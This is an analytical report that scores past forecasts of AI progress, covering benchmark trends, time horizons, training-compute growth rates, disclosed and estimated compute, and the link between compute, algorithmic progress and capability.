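In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the ECI rose by 15.5 points a year after the 2024 breakpoint, compared with 8.3 before it. Epoch's September 2026 estimate was about 14 points a year, so the faster growth continued for most of another year. That estimate is only partly an out-of-sample test, because it uses a different method and much of the same data.

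The record in September was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 171 by 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch gave that model a score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter and described it as above the earlier trend. Those three extra points equal between two and three months of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later.

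Two models released in the same month are weak evidence of a new rate, and a record score is more likely to be lucky than unlucky. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has doubled since October 2025, but that is a separate claim from one about the frontier, because a single company can gain faster than the frontier while it is catching up. If the whole frontier had been moving at 28 points a year since late 2025, Epoch's September estimate would probably have been well above 14.

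The ECI has stayed much closer to its trend than most single benchmarks have to theirs, as Owen's results would suggest. An index can also add harder tests as models master the old ones.

### Low starting scores and ceilings

Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but fails where scores are near zero. A straight line through such scores may not reach the maximum score for decades or even centuries, so Erdil expected forecasters who relied on these lines to underestimate progress badly.

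Two benchmarks launched later in 2025 support this. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 93 | 6.6 |
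| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 39 | 3.3 |

Epoch AI revised the Tier 4 problems between the two scores, so the tests were not exactly the same, but the revisions cannot explain a gain this large.

Fitting a line to logits would have helped less than it seems, because a low score is based on very few successes. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so a score of 2.5% means six completed projects. If the best model six months earlier had completed four, the logit trend would predict about 6% for November 2026. If it had completed two, the trend would predict about 22%. A difference of two projects nearly quadruples the forecast, and both forecasts are far below 41%.

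How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. In Anthropic's comparison, the previous leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%, and Claude Fable 5.2 then scored nearly twice that. A forecast of 25% for autumn 2026 would have looked slightly high in October and much too low in November.

When scores are close to 100%, large forecast errors look small in percentage points. A forecast of 90% on Tier 4 for September 2026 would have missed by less than 8 points, but in logits that error is as large as predicting 50% when the answer is 82%. Benchmark forecasts can therefore appear to become more accurate just as the benchmark stops being informative. At its average rate of gain, the Tier 4 score would have passed 100% about 11 days after the last measurement.

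### What the errors have in common

Most of these forecasts were too low. The main exceptions are the *AI 2027* figures for 2025, the robustness forecast, and probably Cotra's revised guess. In early 2025, Greenblatt also saw reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by that August, more than three times the horizon METR measured for GPT-5.

The pattern is weaker than it looks from the number of misses, because the horizon forecasts for 2026 all depended on how good the same few models turned out to be. Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide little more evidence than one forecast. The 2022 misses on MATH and MMLU are also closely related. Perhaps four of the surprises are separate, and if each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would miss in the same direction one time in eight.

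Trends fitted to models released since 2024 gave more accurate forecasts than trends fitted to models released since 2019. This matches the earlier calculations for a rate that rises by more than about 40% and stays at the new level. It does not show that short windows are generally better, because the period contains only one such change. If growth had slowed in 2025, the longer window would have given more accurate forecasts.

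The most accurate forecast of time horizons was an exponential at the recent growth rate. The S-curve from the ICML paper was too low within months, and the steep curve on the *AI 2027* chart was too high. But an exponential and a gently steepening curve barely differ over a year or two, so these results are weak evidence about which will be right in 2030.

Selection is also a problem, because people remember forecasts that missed badly or came from well-known authors. Readers singled out SWE-bench in 2025 partly because the score was so far behind the forecast. The persuasion tournament and Steinhardt's commission are better evidence than any single famous forecast, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and published results for all of them. Most of their AI forecasts were also too low, which makes it less likely that selection created the whole pattern.

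A forecaster might add a correction for past underestimates. That correction would itself be a trend fitted to a handful of related outcomes, and it could easily be too large. Cotra's small upward adjustment in January 2026 was not enough, and the much larger one in March was probably too much.

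## Scoring past forecasts of training compute

Researchers have published trends in training compute since 2018, so the earlier trends can be compared with what developers later built. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, by Amodei and Hernandez, reported a doubling time of 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), covered many more systems, and Epoch AI updated its results in May 2024.

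| Fit | Systems | Which ones count | Start | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | Well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time | 2012 | 11.5x | None given |
| 2022, regular-scale | 72 | Milestone systems except the largest | 2010 | 4.3x | 2.5x–6.9x (95%) |
| 2022, large-scale | 16 | Systems far above others of their time | September 2015 | 2.3x | 1.6x–2.9x (95%) |
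| 2024, notable | 333 | Highly cited, record-setting, historic or widely used | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x (90%) |
| 2024, frontier | Part of the 333 | The ten largest to date at release | About 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x (90%) |

The first and last points of the 2018 series are enough to reproduce its growth rate. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months.

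### Why the rate changed

The slower growth found in 2022 came mainly from the years after 2017 and had little to do with the larger dataset. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 of their own systems over the period that OpenAI had used, the doubling time was 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. Large-scale systems doubled their compute every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017, and every 8.7 months from then on. The earlier line fitted the data closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but this did not indicate that growth would slow.

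Sevilla and colleagues thought that either a single trend had slowed or companies had started a separate class of very expensive systems in late 2015. They favoured the second explanation but were not confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that matched. Other thresholds made little difference, moving the doubling time from 10.3 months to at most 11.6.

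The faster frontier growth in the 2024 update came partly from new models, such as GPT-4, and partly from a new definition. The old definition of large-scale systems gives growth of 3.7x a year, and the new ten-largest rule gives 5.3x, on the same data from 2010 to 2024.

There was probably also a real slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI found one in the ten-largest series even after excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. When it tested a trend with a break against a single trend, the p-value was about one in seven million. Searching over break dates would not explain a value that small, although the errors may not be independent. One possible cause is that early experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, but Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

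### What the 2018 rate implied

OpenAI said that the trend could continue for several more years and that cost would eventually limit it. It did not forecast a particular size or date, but the rate implies specific numbers. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so AlphaGo Zero used about $2 \times 10^{23}$.

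Extending the 2018 rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, from October 2017 gives about $10^{26}$ operations by May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. That is more than 300 times what GPT-3 used. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, it gives about $10^{29}$, more than 5,000 times the estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ that GPT-4 used. At that rate, a system trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have appeared in 2019.

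A simple cost calculation would have exposed the problem. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. At that rate, spending must grow almost ninefold a year for compute to grow 11.5-fold. Starting from $5 million in 2018, the hardware for one run would cost about $280 billion in 2023 and $2.5 trillion in 2024. Longer training runs would reduce these costs, but not by enough to sustain the trend for long.

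### How the later rates did

The later rates can be compared by starting them all from GPT-3 and extending them to GPT-4's release:

| Rate | Predicted compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 fit, 11.5x | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 14 times too high |
| 2022 large-scale fit, 2.3x | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 6 times too low |
| 2022 regular-scale fit, 4.3x | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | About right |
| Notable models before GPT-3, 3.2x | $8 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.6 times too low |
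| Frontier models before GPT-3, 6.9x | $7 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.3 times too high |

The large-scale trend was meant to describe systems like GPT-4, but even the top of its interval gives only about a third of GPT-4's compute. The regular-scale rate came much closer, although Sevilla and colleagues had fitted it to smaller systems. This is evidence against treating the largest systems as a separate, slower trend, but GPT-4 is only one outcome and its compute is an estimate.

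Epoch AI also checked its 2024 growth rate against GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year came close to the training compute of both models, but both were in the data used to estimate that rate. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test. The same extrapolation gives between $4 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations for that date, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$.

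### Choosing the frontier

AlphaGo Zero has a large effect on these trends because it used far more training compute than other systems of its time. Epoch AI leaves it and AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit because most of their training compute went to simulating games. With both systems included, growth since 2018 is 3.3x a year if the lines before and after the break have to meet, and 4.35x if the trend can jump. Without them, the rates are 4.2x and 4.8x. Over four years, the highest of these rates produces more than four times as much growth as the lowest.

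Leaving the two systems out is reasonable for forecasting language models. But a forecaster in 2018 would have had to make that choice before knowing they were outliers, and AlphaGo Zero was the end point of OpenAI's trend.

Changing how many models count as frontier has little effect on the estimated growth in training compute. Any cut-off between the five largest and the twenty largest gives growth of 5.2x to 5.4x a year since 2010. Restricting the data to one type of model has a bigger effect. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, largely because they started small and were catching up with other systems. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year after mid-2020.

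Across OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, training compute grew by an estimated 10.9x a year (90% interval 4x to 63x), or one doubling every 3.5 months. A chart of only these models would seem to confirm the 2018 trend almost exactly, even though five models leave the growth rate uncertain.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. If a paper described the model and its data, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation rate, usually 33%. For AlexNet the two methods differed by 7%, but OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

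Developers now often disclose neither the model's size nor the hardware, so outsiders have to infer both. For a language model, the counting method reduces to approximately

$$C = 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data.

One outside estimate, by Vladimir Nesov, put the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Nesov inferred the models' size partly from what Anthropic charges to run them. The estimate corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter.

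Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, then stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under $10^{26}$ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes training after the initial stage.

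In a reply there, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. The formula then gives $7 \times 10^{25}$, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Both sets of assumptions seemed plausible, so an error of this size is easy to make.

Willison (2025) reproduces an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ model. Adding more models to a trend does not average out errors that all run in the same direction.

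### What the disclosure does to the trend

Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would put the largest training run at between $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ and $5.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations by mid-2026, more than ten times the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. The trend could still hold, because it describes the largest runs and other developers may have made bigger ones. Kaplan's "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more. But the most capable models are no longer necessarily among the largest by compute, so a forecaster has to specify whether the trend describes the largest runs or the most capable models.

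Overestimates of recent models' training compute would also make the fitted trend too steep. Suppose a six-year fit with evenly spaced models gives growth of 5x a year, and every estimate from the final year is three times too high. Correcting them lowers the rate to about 4.3x a year. The change is smaller if only some of those estimates are wrong.

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its data or its trend estimate in the few days since Kaplan's statement. Its current estimate, which predates the statement, is that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

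A shortage of computing power probably does not explain the small runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers using large amounts of compute for experiments to find better training methods. A forecast of a company's total compute could therefore be right while a forecast of its largest training run is much too high.

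### From compute to capability

Forecasting capability from compute takes two more steps. The forecaster needs a rate of *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute required to reach a given ability, and a formula linking compute to ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which gives

$$\text{yearly capability gain} = k\,(\ln g_C + \ln g_A)$$

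where $g_C$ is the yearly growth factor for training compute, $g_A$ is the factor for algorithmic efficiency, and $k$ is the gain from each unit of log compute. The central estimates are 0.168 for $k$ and about 6 for $g_A$. If compute grows 5x a year, capability rises by 0.57 units a year, close to the observed 0.55. The match is not independent evidence, because the paper calculates algorithmic progress from the gains that compute does not explain.

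The estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a range of 1x to 50x. A different definition of the frontier gives 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. Earlier estimates were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. A 2024 estimate was about 3x a year. These studies measured different abilities, so the increase does not show that algorithmic progress has sped up.

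Treating the steps as independent and combining their extremes gives a range from 4x (4 × 1) to 300x (6 × 50) a year for compute and algorithms together. Over three years, that compounds to between 64-fold and 27 million-fold. Nearly all of the spread comes from the algorithmic estimate.

This exaggerates the uncertainty if compute keeps growing as before, because errors in $k$ and in algorithmic progress largely cancel. The paper estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models:

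| Family | $k$ | Algorithmic progress per year | Capability gain, compute growing 5x | Capability gain, compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 0.59 | 0.40 |

If compute grows 5x a year, the three families give almost the same forecast, with a doubling time of about 3.8 months under the paper's conversion to time horizons. If compute stops growing, the same conversion gives doubling times between 5.6 and 8.7 months, depending on the family.

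Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. If runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress could slow as well, which would make the last column of the table too optimistic.

The link to ability is also weaker for models that developers improve after initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation settings differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

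A forecaster who only wants to predict capability can skip these steps and extrapolate the capability scores directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this and forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Kaplan's correction changes the explanation of past progress more than the measured progress. If compute per model grew 3.5x a year instead of 5x, algorithmic efficiency must have grown about 8.6x a year instead of 6x to produce the same gains.
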